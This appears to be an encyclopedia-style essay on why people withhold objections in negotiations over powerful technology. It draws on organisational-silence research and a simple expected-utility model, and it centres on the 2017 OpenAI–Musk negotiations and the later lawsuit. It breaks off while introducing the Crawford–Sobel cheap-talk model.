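# Candour and withheld objections in negotiations over powerful technology

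## What it means to withhold an objection, and why people do it

In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two founders of the AI laboratory OpenAI, emailed Elon Musk, who was funding it, and Sam Altman, a fellow founder. They explained why they had kept several concerns about a proposed deal to themselves: "We didn't raise them because we were afraid to." Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email.

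A withheld objection is a reason against a proposal that a participant considers important but does not share with those deciding. People withhold objections in every kind of negotiation, but it matters more when the subject is a powerful technology, because much of the harm from a bad decision falls on people who had no part in the negotiation, and because those who understand the technology often need money, permission or business from the other side. Documented cases include the atomic scientists of the 1940s, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the 2026 disputes between AI companies, their staff, outside evaluators and governments.

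Candour, by contrast, means telling the other party what one believes about the matters that bear on the decision, including what is unwelcome. A softened objection falls between candour and silence, because the speaker states it more weakly or vaguely than they hold it. For example, an engineer who expects a valve to fail might tell the customer that it "may merit further study". This may leave the customer worse informed than silence would, because it suggests that someone looked at the valve and was not alarmed.

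### Lies, prices and doubts

Lying in a negotiation means saying something false. A laboratory that fails a safety test lies if it tells its funder that it passed, and withholds if it never mentions the test. In practice the difference is small, because a laboratory that has kept quiet about the test lies as soon as the funder asks whether there is anything else to know and it answers "no".

Bargaining reserve means keeping private how much one would accept. A laboratory that asks for $10 million but would settle for $7 million need not disclose the lower figure, because the funder has a private limit too and both sides know it. Reserve is no longer innocent when it hides a fact about risk. If a supplier would take a low price because it knows the machine will break within a year, it can keep that price private, but it should tell the buyer that the machine will break.

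If a reviewer cannot tell from the test results whether a fault matters, and tells the funder so, the reviewer has withheld nothing. A participant with no opinion has withheld nothing either. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect silence, distinguishes employees who seldom speak because they have nothing to suggest from those who consciously suppress a view. But doubt is a tempting excuse for staying silent. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance of a reactor leak has a serious objection, even if they believe the reactor will probably be fine.

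An observer usually cannot tell whether someone is withholding an objection or has none. Most of the evidence therefore comes from what people admit afterwards in interviews, inquiries and lawsuits. These accounts can be unreliable, because after a disaster it is comfortable to remember having had doubts.

### Six motives

The most obvious reason to withhold an objection is fear of losing money or access. A participant's dependence is how much he or she would lose if the other party withdrew money, access, approval or employment. The greater it is, the more the participant has to fear. Where the other party would withdraw any of these as punishment for speaking, the fear is of retaliation. Dependence feels much like powerlessness, and NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. The finding comes from a laboratory experiment,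 a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan.

Fear of harming a relationship can stop people from objecting even when no money is at stake. They want colleagues and partners to keep liking and trusting them, and they want to spare others embarrassment. This motive is easy to underrate because it looks like good manners.

Some people stay silent because they think speaking is futile. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, uses the established term "acquiescent" silence for this resignation and contrasts it with "quiescent" or "defensive" silence, in which a person weighs the risks of speaking and judges silence safer. The two need different remedies, because a guarantee against punishment doesn't help a doctor who expects the hospital to ignore the complaint. Managers can teach people that speaking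 is futile. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* links silence to practices such as routinely failing to respond to suggestions and treating dissent as disloyalty in promotion decisions.

Someone who stays silent for personal gain, unlike someone who stays silent out of fear, wants the deal to go through. A founder who expects valuable shares has a reason not to look hard at the clause that worries everyone else, and the OpenAI founders gave their own equity as one of the reasons they had not pressed harder. People with this motive may not feel that they are concealing anything, because they find the objection less interesting than they otherwise would.

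Strategic concealment means withholding information to gain an advantage. A company may hide a defect because the regulator would refuse approval if it knew, or save an objection to trade for a concession in a later round. Protection from retaliation does not prevent this, because the company is not keeping quiet out of fear.

Finally, a law or contract may stop a person from raising an objection they want to raise. Secrecy rules do this, and so do non-disparagement agreements, in which a person promises not to criticise an organisation, often in return for money or equity. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company under an agreement on scope and publication, and that agreement may bar them from publishing the finding the public would most want to hear. Some contracts require silence for good reasons, such as keeping trade secrets or weapon designs from people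 who would misuse them, and the person who signed may have thought the terms fair.

These motives mix. They are also hard to separate from outside, since fear, greed and resignation all produce the same quiet meeting.

### What employees say about their own silence

In the best-known attempt to ask people directly, *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, financial services, new media, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. They recruited them from four part-time MBA classes at one university. Thirty-four of the employees (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a superior. Only about half felt generally comfortable raising problems, and 23% said outright that they did not.

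People often stayed silent about ordinary workplace matters. The most common was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which came up in 37.5% of interviews, followed by problems with the organisation's processes or performance (35%). Ethics and fairness came up in 20%. When asked why they stayed silent, 30% of respondents mentioned fear of a bad label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% fear of damaging a relationship, 25% a belief that speaking up would be futile, 22.5% fear of retaliation and 20% fear of harming someone else. Respondents also cited their circumstances, including their own inexperience or junior position (32.5%), a hierarchical or unsupportive organisation (30%) and a poor relationship with their supervisor (20%).

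A sample of 40 is too small to support a firm ranking of these fears. The percentages represent 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8 people, so each step down the list, from labels to harm to others, is a difference of one respondent. Still, respondents mentioned social fears at least as often as the fear of losing a job or promotion. Milliken and colleagues explain why these social fears matter. Once colleagues regard someone as a complainer, they trust that person less, leave them out of discussions and cooperate less readily, which harms the person's work and then their career.

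Silence was also often collective. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 reported that colleagues knew of the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. A problem can therefore be well known among employees without their managers hearing of it.

The widely cited 85% figure needs careful interpretation. It counts people who had been silent at least once, which is a low threshold, and doesn't measure how often they were silent or whether their objections were right. The respondents were fairly young and had volunteered for a study whose subject was announced beforehand, which may have attracted people who had such an experience to report. Milliken and colleagues also saw a bias in the other direction, since MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak up.

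### Unspoken rules

People who stay silent out of fear have at least noticed that they could speak. Detert and Edmondson (2011) argue in *Implicit Voice Theories* that much silence comes from beliefs about when speaking is risky or inappropriate, which people take for granted and seldom examine. The first of their four studies drew on interviews in a large corporation. Edmondson later wrote in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that the interviews covered more than 230 employees, at all levels and in all regions of a multinational high-technology company, but Larsen's summary in *In the Presence of Power* gives 190. The second study used a survey to see whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and the other two developed questionnaires for five of the beliefs. The questionnaire scores helped predict silence even after allowing for the predictors researchers already used.

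Larsen and Ju, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Empowered to Break the Silence*, describe the five beliefs in similar terms:

- The boss is attached to the way things are done now, and will take a suggestion as personal criticism.
- One needs solid data, or a complete solution, before speaking.
- One should not go past the boss by raising a matter in front of the boss's own superiors.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of other people.
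- Speaking up damages a career.

Four of the five rules concern authority and face. The other, that people should have data before they object, deserves the most attention in negotiations over new technology, because people often have a worry years before there is evidence to settle it. Anyone who follows that rule will keep quiet while an objection could still change the design.

In the interviews, employees held back ideas for improvement as well as bad news, which simple fear does not explain well. According to a passage from the 2011 paper, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, reluctance to speak can feel less like fear than like "a sense of inappropriateness".

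Researchers disagree about where the rules come from. Detert and Edmondson traced them to early experience with parents, teachers and coaches. Glassenberg (2012) supports that view in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*. Across four organisations, people in the same team did not hold especially similar beliefs, and prompting people to feel anger or fear did not change those beliefs. But in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues studied 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations and found that teams and whole organisations did share the beliefs. The second study covers far more workplaces and probably deserves more weight on this point, but it cannot show that workplaces create the beliefs because it did not follow employees over time. The origin matters because a funder or regulator can do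 more about lessons people learned recently at work than about those they learned in childhood.

All this research concerns employees and their bosses. A start-up facing an investor, or a company facing a regulator, is formally a separate party with its own lawyers and interests, and may object more readily than a junior employee would. The findings apply best where one party depends heavily on the other.

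### Leaving, speaking and pretending

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the basic choices, exit and voice, their usual names in 1970. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. His retrospective essay *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* explains that exit had seemed generally costless unless loyalty held a person back, whereas voice usually takes time, effort and perhaps money. A laboratory with one possible funder is worse off than Hirschman's dissatisfied customer, because exit would ruin the laboratory and voice may lead to exit.

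The economist Timur Kuran studied people who go beyond silence and express agreement they do not feel. He defined preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). When many people do this, a policy that most of them dislike can look popular, and each takes the others' apparent approval as a reason to conform.

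### When silence pays

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent with an expected-utility calculation, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A sensible person who reasons this way can stay silent about something that everyone would be better off hearing.

Suppose raising an objection has a 0.2 chance of averting a loss of 100, and the objector would bear a tenth of that loss. Speaking also carries a 0.3 chance of losing the objector funding worth 50. The objector expects to gain 0.2 × 100 × 0.1 = 2 and lose 0.3 × 50 = 15 by speaking, so silence is better for them by 13. But the expected gain to all the parties together from speaking is 0.2 × 100 = 20.

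The joint gain is 20 only if withdrawn funding is a transfer, where the speaker loses 50 and the funder keeps it. If a breakdown destroyed the 50, the joint gain would fall to 5. If it destroyed more than about 67, silence would be better for the whole group. People who defend reticence as a way to keep a good project alive are in effect claiming that a breakdown would destroy that much, and sometimes they are right.

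Write *p* for the chance that the objection averts the loss, *s* for the speaker's share of the loss, *L* for its size, *q* for the chance of losing the funding and *D* for what the funding is worth to the speaker. Speaking pays the speaker when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *q* × *D*

| Change to the example | Speaker expects to gain | Speaker expects to lose | Does speaking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 15 | No |
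| Another funder would replace 45 of the 50 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Chance of losing the funding falls to 0.03 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Chance of averting the loss rises to 0.8 | 8 | 15 | No |
| Speaker bears the whole loss | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Chance of averting the loss is 0.6 and speaker's share is 0.3 | 18 | 15 | Yes |

The second row shows the value of an outside option, which is what a participant can fall back on if the talks fail. The same person with the same worry voices it when a replacement funder is available.

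Even if a better hearing made the objection certain to avert the loss, the speaker would gain only 10 against an expected cost of 15. A formal dissent channel, a written procedure under which someone with authority must record and answer an objection, will therefore go unused in a case like this one if it leaves the funding at risk. Raising the speaker's share of the loss would be enough by itself only if that share exceeded three-quarters, and few people who negotiate over a powerful technology bear anything like that much of the harm it could do.

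Personal gain can also discourage someone from objecting. If a successful objection would save the speaker from a loss of 10 but wipe out their shares worth 10, they would gain nothing overall. They would then have no self-interested reason to speak, even if retaliation were impossible.

The same arithmetic explains why people soften objections. Suppose mild wording cuts the chance of losing the funding to 0.02 and the chance of averting the loss to 0.12. The speaker now expects to gain 1.2 and lose 1, so the objection is worth raising mildly even though it was not worth raising bluntly, but the group's expected gain drops from 20 to 12.

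In principle, the other parties could pay the speaker for the warning. They bear nine-tenths of the possible loss, so they expect to gain 18 from hearing it and could pay the speaker 14 and still come out ahead. But they do not know that the speaker has a warning to give. They can promise in advance not to punish bad news, but such a promise may be cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that people can make at no loss to themselves and that nobody can check. Some decisions are also hidden profiles, in which the best choice becomes clear only if members pool facts that each holds alone. In these cases, it may be that no participant knows how much their own information is worth.

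Real speakers do not know *q* either. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people recall information that fits their fear, and so may overestimate the danger. A speaker who perceives a risk of 0.3 when the true risk is 0.03 will stay silent by mistake, and a funder who has visibly rewarded an unwelcome objection in the past can easily correct that mistake. The unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson describe are harder to change with incentives, because people who follow them never calculate whether speaking up is worth the risk.

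## OpenAI's founders and Elon Musk, 2017

Brockman and Sutskever admitted their fear about ten weeks into a negotiation with Musk, their main funder. When Musk helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, he had expected to be one of several large donors. By November 2017, according to Brockman's notes of a conversation with him, Musk was providing 70% of the cash. The notes appear in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI's post responding to Musk's lawsuit against it.

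Much of the correspondence is public because of that lawsuit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts the emails from court filings and from OpenAI's posts in date order. They are good evidence of what people wrote, but weaker evidence of what they told one another in meetings and calls. Both sides also chose what to release with a court case in mind.

### The need for money

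On 12 June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems, within one or two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to stop computing power from being a constraint.

A month later Sutskever sent a fuller plan. He wanted to go from 600 processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. These would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially. He thought OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, with less than $10 billion of hardware in total. He also wanted to expand the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. He wrote that raising the money was the largest part of the plan outside the laboratory's direct control.

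Musk and the founders agreed early on that a non-profit might not be able to raise the money OpenAI needed. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk now doubted the non-profit was the right structure, and that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Brockman proposed a for-profit company for research and hardware, to start in 2018. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step. At this stage nobody was hiding a wish for a for-profit, but they had not yet agreed who would control it.

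### Musk's terms

According to OpenAI (2024), Musk that autumn demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI is his opponent in court, but the surviving messages support most of its account.

The founders seem to have resisted at first. Brockman testified in 2026 about a meeting at Musk's mansion in August 2017. Musk had given him and Sutskever new Teslas beforehand, and Brockman told the court he thought Musk wanted them to feel "indebted", according to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman testifies that Elon Musk demanded full control* (2026) summarises the rest of his account. The others refused to give Musk unequivocal control of the new company. Musk said "I decline", stormed around the table, picked up a painting that Sutskever had commissioned for him and asked Brockman when he would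 leave OpenAI. This is Brockman's memory of an argument almost nine years earlier, and he was a defendant in the case.

A document from the time shows that the objection about control did reach Musk that month. Brockman and Sutskever discussed their worries with Zilis over a weekend, and just after midnight on 28 August she sent Musk a summary. Their one non-negotiable point, as she understood it, was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Zilis thought they would accept Musk having nearly full control at first if he gave the company five to ten hours a week, others could overrule him in extreme cases, and power was sure to spread after two or three years. They also wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start, and to hold stakes somewhat larger than a tenth of Musk's. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying"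 and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company.

The talks went on all the same. In messages of 4 September between Brockman and Zilis, one of them described Musk as fairly non-negotiable about holding 50–60% of the shares. (The archive gives this message to Brockman and OpenAI's 2024 post gives it to Zilis. Whoever wrote it was reporting Musk's position at second hand.)

Musk set out his plan for the board on 13 September. The first investors, mainly Musk himself, would appoint four directors. The ordinary shareholders would elect three, who would in practice be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to twelve members and probably to sixteen. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, the smallest share he would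 be comfortable with.

Musk also wanted all but one of the existing directors to approve each new director. On a board of seven that means six votes, so his four appointees, if they voted together, could reject every newcomer and keep their majority for as long as he wanted. The three founders could block newcomers too, but this would only preserve Musk's majority. Musk may not have intended this. He wrote that if everyone else they invited to join was truly against them, they should probably lose.

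Two days later Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that was to become the new OpenAI. According to notes of a call that month, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that he was "pretty excited about doing this with you".

The last piece was a non-solicit agreement, a promise not to recruit an organisation's staff after leaving it. The published emails don't give its exact terms, and the two versions of the "Honest Thoughts" email differ on its place in the deal. In the archive, Sutskever and Brockman were considering their final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement". In OpenAI's 2024 post, the wording is "(even the non-solicit agreement)", which makes it sound like one more concession they were ready to make. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. Under either wording, the agreement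 would have weakened that outside option, because they could still leave but would have had trouble taking a team with them.

### "Honest Thoughts"

Sutskever sent the email with that subject line to Musk and Altman at 2:08 PM on 20 September, copying Zilis and Musk's aide Sam Teller. He and Brockman both signed it. They wrote that while weighing their final commitment the day before, they had realised it was a mistake to keep several important concerns to themselves. They named three fears: harming the relationship, having Musk and Altman think less of them, and losing the two men as partners. Only the third is about what they stood to lose if the deal failed. The other two are the social fears that Milliken and colleagues found among ordinary employees, though Sutskever and Brockman were negotiating over what they believed might be the most important technology in history.

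Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this. But he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge, and they took this as a sign of how much control mattered to him. They feared he would decide to keep control once the company came close to AGI. By then, they argued, their freedom to resign would make little difference, because the company would matter more than any individual in it. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. Brockman and Sutskever shared that worry, and thought it foolish to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

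They had a smaller concern about Cerebras, a chip company OpenAI was thinking of buying. They expected Musk to buy it through Tesla, whose duty to its shareholders might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

Brockman and Sutskever's complaints to Altman were shorter and more personal. They wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements because they did not understand what he was trying to maximise, or why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They said his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected with his political goals.

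They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for not pressing on control because they "thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI. They wrote that Altman had acted as a counterweight to Musk and had stood his ground on long-term control when they were ready to avoid the question.

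That compliment is hard to reconcile with their questions about Altman's motives. Altman may have resisted because he thought Musk's terms were dangerous, because he wanted to be chief executive himself, or for both reasons, and his co-founders evidently could not tell. An objection can be correct even when the person making it would gain from it, but Altman's possible gain gave Musk an easy reason to discount anything he said about control. Brockman and Sutskever were the most credible objectors, since they offered in the email to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. Musk would have found the same objections harder to dismiss coming from them, but they had kept silent.

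### Nine minutes

They asked to meet that day. Musk replied at 2:17 PM, nine minutes after the email, that this was "the final straw". He said they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He would provide no more money until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. "Discussions are over," he wrote. At 3:08 PM he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer available. Altman wrote at 9:17 the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

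These times come from the archive and match the copy that Internal Tech Emails took from the court case. OpenAI's 2024 post prints 2:17 PM on all three replies, almost certainly by a copying error. The difference matters a little, because Musk had 51 minutes between his two messages and did not soften, and Altman had a night to think. In OpenAI's version, Musk seems to rule out the old deal in the same minute as he ends the talks, and Altman seems to give up on a for-profit at once.

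By 22 September Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis that they would like to continue with the non-profit, and that they understood they would have to guarantee not to go off and do something else. Altman told her that he also wanted to continue with the non-profit structure, but that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he had found inconsistent and at times childish. He said he needed ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. The email had therefore damaged both relationships that Brockman and Sutskever had been afraid of damaging.

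Zilis also recorded how much they thought they could raise without a for-profit. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman was confident only of tens of millions, but he mentioned another possible donor who disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI dropped it. He put the figure at $100 million. Two days after losing their deal with Musk, they thought they had at least some way to continue. Working this out before the talks would have been useful and might have made them less afraid.

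### Brockman's journal, November 2017

The September email and what Brockman wrote in his private journal that November raise different questions, though most accounts treat them as one episode. In September, Brockman and Sutskever had withheld their doubts about a deal they were about to join. The question in November was whether they were hiding a plan from Musk, who still sat on OpenAI's board and might start donating again.

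According to OpenAI's 2026 post, Zilis told the pair in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the non-profit. This meant giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some period and signing a non-solicitation agreement. They considered the terms but never accepted them. They also asked whether a for-profit with Musk was still possible, and Zilis said it might be after six to nine months. A few weeks later Musk began to argue that OpenAI should merge into Tesla.

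On 6 November Brockman recorded that he and Sutskever had concluded over breakfast that "we truly want the b-corp", their name for a public benefit corporation. In notes that OpenAI gives the same date, he worked out what to tell Musk. They could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they started a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". Instead they would say they had concerns at the moment and wanted to see how fundraising went. He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He could not imagine turning OpenAI into a for-profit without a nasty fight, and he expected Musk to accuse them, "correctly", of having been dishonest at the end, since they still hoped for a for-profit without him. He wrote too that converting the non-profit without Musk would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt".

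Musk's lawyers quoted the most damaging of these lines as evidence that his co-founders had secret plans and worried about concealing them. OpenAI replied in January 2026 that the preference for a for-profit "was not a secret", since the founders had shared their thinking with Musk and his key staff. It added that nobody ever told Musk his terms had been accepted. According to OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever rejected the terms because they thought it would be deceptive to accept them and then create a for-profit without his approval.

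OpenAI's reply is convincing on one point. Musk knew that the founders liked the idea of a for-profit, because he had negotiated one with them all summer and had arranged for a company to be registered for the purpose. The founder who wrote in his journal that he must not say something because it would be a lie was also trying, at least in that sentence, to be honest.

The reply doesn't address Brockman's worry, though. He expected Musk to complain that they had hidden their wish for a for-profit *without him*, and OpenAI acknowledges that they "privately considered" removing Musk from the board. Brockman's draft statement also looks like a softened objection. Every word of it could be true, and a listener would still think the founders were undecided about fundraising, when they had largely decided what they wanted but not how to get it.

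In his notes, Brockman described a meeting at which Musk doubted that anyone would give OpenAI billions but was "super supportive" of their trying. The published extracts do not show whether Musk also learned that they would prefer a for-profit he did not run. Brockman listed three options, in order, but no finished plan. The options were a for-profit with a suitable control structure, a well-funded non-profit, and leaving to do their own thing. He also wrote that Sutskever felt they morally should not kick Musk out and should try to make the non-profit work.

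Musk was deciding whether to resume giving to a charity, and its leaders' intention to turn it into something else would matter to almost any donor making that decision. Their silence about that intention is therefore hard to treat as ordinary bargaining reserve. Not telling Musk that they would like him gone is easier to defend, since few people tell a partner that and nobody thinks they must. Fear had less to do with the silence than it did in September. Brockman was worried about a rival effort inside Tesla and noted that they held a "great position of power" which could disappear quickly, so the silence was closer to strategic concealment.

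### Musk v. OpenAI

In January 2018, by OpenAI's account, Musk supported a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a digital currency, and then changed his mind. On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in February he left the board. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, its leaders sent him the announcement in advance, and he asked only that they make clear he had no financial interest in it. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the purpose for which he had given $38 million.

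On 15 January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in Oakland, California, refused to dismiss the whole case. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that she left a jury to decide claims that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and committed fraud, and that Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, had helped it break its duties to donors. She dismissed a claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself. On fraud, she compared Zilis's September 2017 message, which said that Brockman would like to continue with the non-profit, with his journal entry from two months later. His notes, she wrote in a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". At that stage a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find for the person suing, so she did not rule on whether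 Brockman had deceived anyone. OpenAI published its longer extracts from the journal on 16 January.

At the trial that spring, both sides used the events of 2017 to attack each other's character. TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) reports that Brockman told the jury Musk had stormed out when refused absolute control, and that he had thought Musk was about to hit him. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Musk's lawyer asked Brockman about his OpenAI stake, by then worth almost $30 billion, and about a 2017 journal entry in which he had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry is embarrassing, but it mostly confirms what he and Sutskever had told Musk in the September email, that the thought of money had affected their judgement. The judge said that the trial,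 like many, came down to whom the jurors would believe, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The verdict form covered only the time limit, so the jurors did not have to say whom they believed about 2017. They never reached the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). OpenAI won the case, but no court has ruled on whether its founders were honest with Musk, their donor.

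Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Despite its headline, The Decoder's article reports only a promise to file an appeal, as does the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

### Did the silence matter?

The September email can be read as evidence that Brockman and Sutskever nearly made a bad agreement because they had withheld their objections. OpenAI says that its founders "came close to accepting Elon's terms", and according to the email they were about to make a final commitment the day before it was sent. Musk had already had the company registered. If Brockman and Sutskever had kept quiet for another week, they might well have signed.

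There are two difficulties with this. First, Musk already knew they objected to absolute control. Zilis had told him on 28 August and, if Brockman's testimony is right, they had also refused him in person that month. The September email says they had not raised their concerns, but that is too simple. They seem to have raised the main one, met with anger, retreated to asking for conditions, and then stopped pressing even for those. This kind of silence is easy to miss because everyone involved can remember that the subject came up. Second, Altman had not given in, and the published emails do not show whether the others could have gone ahead without him.

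Whether the agreement would have been bad is also a matter of judgement. The rule for adding directors supports the founders' fear, since Musk could have kept his majority for as long as he wished. But they were predicting how he would behave years later. The obvious alternative also had some of the same problem, as OpenAI's dispute over Altman's dismissal in 2023 showed.

On another reading, the candour came too late and broke the partnership. Musk was writing warmly about the talks on 13 September, but he ended them on the 20th, nine minutes after the email arrived. The email also presented the objection badly. Brockman and Sutskever combined a grave charge against Musk, several doubts about Altman and a confession in a single message, copied it to two of Musk's staff and offered no alternative beyond the remark that "some other structure" could avoid the danger. Musk had reason to feel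 misled, because he had spent weeks adjusting terms with people who now told him that they had not been speaking frankly. In his reply, he complained that they might leave and that he was paying for their start-up, but he did not address dictatorship.

Earlier candour may even have been working. On 28 August Zilis told Musk that the founders needed a guarantee that power would spread after an initial period. On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which his share of the votes would fall to a quarter. No document shows that the first led to the second, and his proposal lacked the guarantee. But it suggests that he could be annoyed by an objection and still move towards meeting it. If Brockman and Sutskever had replied on the 14th that the rule for adding directors defeated the purpose, they would have given him something specific to fix before he registered the company.

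The last reading is that the dispute over control would have ended the partnership anyway. Musk insisted on initial control, and his co-founders would not accept any one person ending up with absolute control. An agreement could satisfy both only if the co-founders trusted Musk to give up control later, and they did not. Later events fit this reading well. Musk asked for more board seats in October, wanted OpenAI inside Tesla in November, and had left by February. On 28 August he had also told Zilis that he had "had enough", more than three weeks before he told his co-founders. But Zilis reported in October that a for-profit with Musk might still be possible within the year, and in January Musk briefly favoured the digital currency. He changed his mind often enough in these months that it is hard to call any outcome inevitable.

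This last reading probably best explains the break, and the first best explains the effect of the silence. The email cannot have created the conflict over control, which was already at least three weeks old, but it brought it to a head before anyone had signed. If the founders had joined Musk's company and objected two years later, they would have been minority shareholders under a non-solicit, facing a board on which he could still hold a majority. Given what Brockman and Sutskever believed, late candour was far better than none, though it lost them Musk's money, some of Altman's trust and the chance to find out whether Musk would have accepted a properly drafted limit.

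### Other grantees and their funders

The OpenAI case is extreme because few donors sit on a grantee's board and ask to run its successor. More commonly, a charity or research group disagrees with a foundation but hopes for another grant. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American non-profit, surveys grantees confidentially on behalf of their funders and routinely asks how comfortable they feel approaching the funder if a problem arises. It has found that relationships are strongest where grantees think the funder understands their work and is open with them.

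Such surveys are more useful for comparing foundations than for counting withheld objections. A grantee who is comfortable reporting that a project is six months late might still never tell the foundation that its whole strategy is mistaken. Brockman and Sutskever might have given Musk a high score in July 2017, when he was telling them to get the processors they needed.

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk", a paper arguing that research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, relied too heavily on one contested set of values and assumptions. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, Cremer wrote that some colleagues who responded to drafts, including senior scholars, had urged them not to publish. They largely feared offending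 the funders on whom much of the field depended. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the dispute.

Some readers replied that the paper's arguments were weak. This would also explain why a colleague might advise against publishing it, and an author is badly placed to judge which explanation is right. But Cremer says some of the advice explicitly mentioned funding, which a reviewer who only thought the paper was poor would have had no need to bring up. Her account is better evidence of what the colleagues feared than of what the funders would have done. Even if a foundation has never punished a critic, its grantees can still warn one another to keep quiet, and the foundation will not hear about the warnings unless someone like Cremer publishes them.

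## What models and experiments show about decisions made without the objections

A grant-seeker who fears no one can still leave a funder badly informed, simply by wanting a slightly larger grant than the funder would choose to give. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this problem. A sender knows something the receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not lower the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot check it.

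A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes two easy versions of the problem. If a firm asks job applicants how good they are, they will all say "good", and the firm learns nothing. If two people want exactly the same thing, they can tell each other the truth. Crawford and Sobel found that when interests only partly align, the person who knows the truth divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in.

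### A report on a project's merit

In the standard version of the model, a project's merit *m* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Only the applicant knows it. The funder chooses a grant *a* and wants it to match the merit, so the funder's loss is (*a* − *m*)². The applicant wants a grant that is *b* higher than the merit, so their loss is (*a* − *m* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*.

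Let *b* be 0.1, and suppose the funder believes any number the applicant reports. An applicant whose project has merit 0.5 will report 0.6. Once the funder learns to subtract 0.1, the applicant will add 0.2, and the exaggeration will grow until the funder can learn nothing from the numbers.

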